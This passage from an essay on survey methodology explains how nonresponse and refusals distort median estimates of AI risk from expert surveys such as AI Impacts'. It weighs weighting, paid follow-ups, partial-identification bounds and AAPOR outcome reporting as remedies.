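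| | Said 5% | Said 20% | Weight of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 30 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Company researchers | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Unweighted total | 32 | 18 | |
| Weighted total | 47.5 | 52.5 | |

The median is 5% without weighting and 20% with it. The weighted median is better if the 40 company researchers who didn't answer think like the ten who did. But they may have stayed silent because they found the question ridiculous and would all have said 5%, in which case the unweighted median would be correct.

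Dominitz and Manski cite earlier work showing that weighting can increase bias in this way. They call weighting and imputation "useless" when a pollster knows nothing about the people who didn't respond. They note that a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) has questioned whether people who answer polls resemble those who don't, even within the same demographic group. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) says more bluntly that survey designers mostly use weights to implement an assumption that is "implausible" for people who decline voluntary surveys.

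Weighting by employer would still be worth trying on the AI Impacts data, because industry researchers were much less common among respondents. If the weighted and unweighted medians agreed, that would rule out one source of error. Weighting wouldn't correct for the absence of someone like Dietterich, who didn't take part because of his views.

### Going back to the people who refused

The most direct way to learn what people who didn't respond think is to choose some of them at random and try much harder to get an answer. AI Impacts raised the response rate in its 2022 survey from 8% or 9% to about 17% by sending repeated reminders. In its FAQ, the group suggests paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the difference.

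Without a follow-up, the median could be anything from 0% to 100%, but even a small follow-up could narrow that range. Suppose the team picked 200 of the people who hadn't responded and persuaded 160 of them to answer. Those 160 would represent 80% of all non-respondents, leaving only about 17% of the whole population unrepresented. The median would then lie roughly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the combined, properly weighted answers, give or take some sampling error because 160 isn't many.

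Even at $500 each, this would cost $80,000, less than the roughly $100,000 that AI Impacts says it paid participants in the main survey. The remaining 40 people would probably include most of the people who refuse on principle, since money is unlikely to change their minds. Some of those who accepted might type any number just to collect the payment.

For a list of named people, following up means asking each refuser an easier question. Someone who won't give a percentage may still say whether they think the risk is above or below 10%. That answer is often enough for calculating the median, because it matters only whether the person's estimate is above or below the median.

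### Reporting refusals separately, or giving no median

The easiest option is to keep the usual median and print the number of refusals beside it, as in "20% among the 37 people who gave a figure; ten declined". But the number of refusals tends to get dropped when the result is repeated. Dominitz and Manski give an example from May 2024, when the *New York Times* published polls from six American states with a response rate of about 1%. The headline was that Trump led in five of them, and the response rate appeared only briefly near the end of the article.

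Refusals are harder to leave out of a result that counts everyone. If ten refusers were added to Wikipedia's table, a compiler could report that, of the 49 people, 24 put the risk at 10% or more, six put it below 10%, nine gave answers that could fall on either side, such as "5% to 50%", and ten refused. The compiler wouldn't have to calculate midpoints or guess what anyone privately thinks, but would have to choose a cutoff, and a campaigner and a sceptic would probably choose different ones.

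A compiler could also publish no median. That would suit Shendruk, who objects to combining the estimates at all. It is a sensible choice for Wikipedia's table, given the mix of people on it, but readers could still copy the percentages into a spreadsheet and work out a median. They would almost certainly leave out the refusals, so a compiler who omits the median should still publish the number of people who declined.

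### What to publish

AAPOR maintains standard definitions for the outcomes of a pollster's attempts to reach people. They distinguish complete interviews, partial interviews, refusals, and cases where the pollster never made contact, where the person was ineligible, or where eligibility is unknown. With counts for each category, readers can compare response rates between surveys and see how many people refused.

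Grace and colleagues published enough detail to divide the 20,066 email addresses from their 2023 survey in a similar way:

| What happened | People |
|---|---|
| Finished the survey | 2,650 |
| Answered some questions but didn't finish | 128 |
| Opened the survey and answered nothing | 492 |
| Had a working address but never opened the survey | 15,189 |
| Had an address that failed | 1,607 |

Under AAPOR's definitions, someone who opens a survey and answers nothing has implicitly refused. The 15,189 people who never opened it did not necessarily refuse, since some may not have seen the invitation. The survey team's response rate of 15% includes partial answers and leaves out failed addresses. Counting only finished surveys, out of all 20,066 addresses, gives 13%. Either rate is fine if the team explains which one it used.

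Separating refusals from other missing answers can also narrow the bounds. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) shows this with a study of HIV in Malawi, in which some test results were missing only because of careless record-keeping. The carelessness was unrelated to who was infected, so the worst-case calculation can leave those missing results out.

The newspaper that wrote to 60 researchers and executives received 18 figures, 12 refusals and no reply from the other 30. With 42 of the 60 answers missing, the bounds on the median are useless. If the 30 who didn't reply missed the email for reasons unrelated to their opinions, the newspaper can set them aside and calculate bounds for the remaining 30. If all 12 refusers are placed below the 18 figures, the median falls between the third- and fourth-lowest figures. If they are all placed above, it falls between the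 third- and fourth-highest. This range is still wide, but it excludes the most extreme answers at both ends.

The newspaper would have to defend the claim that silence had nothing to do with opinion, which is difficult because a chief executive's silence may be a press office's polite way of refusing. *Using Missing Types* acknowledges that researchers often don't know which reasons for a missing answer are harmless, and that the bounds depend on which ones they treat as harmless. If the newspaper printed all three counts, readers could decide how to treat the 30 silences.

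On a list of named people, each refusal should have its own row, with the date, the question, the person's words and a blank where the percentage would go. Altman's exchange with the reporter in July 2026 would get such a row. People who haven't been asked shouldn't get one, because they haven't refused.
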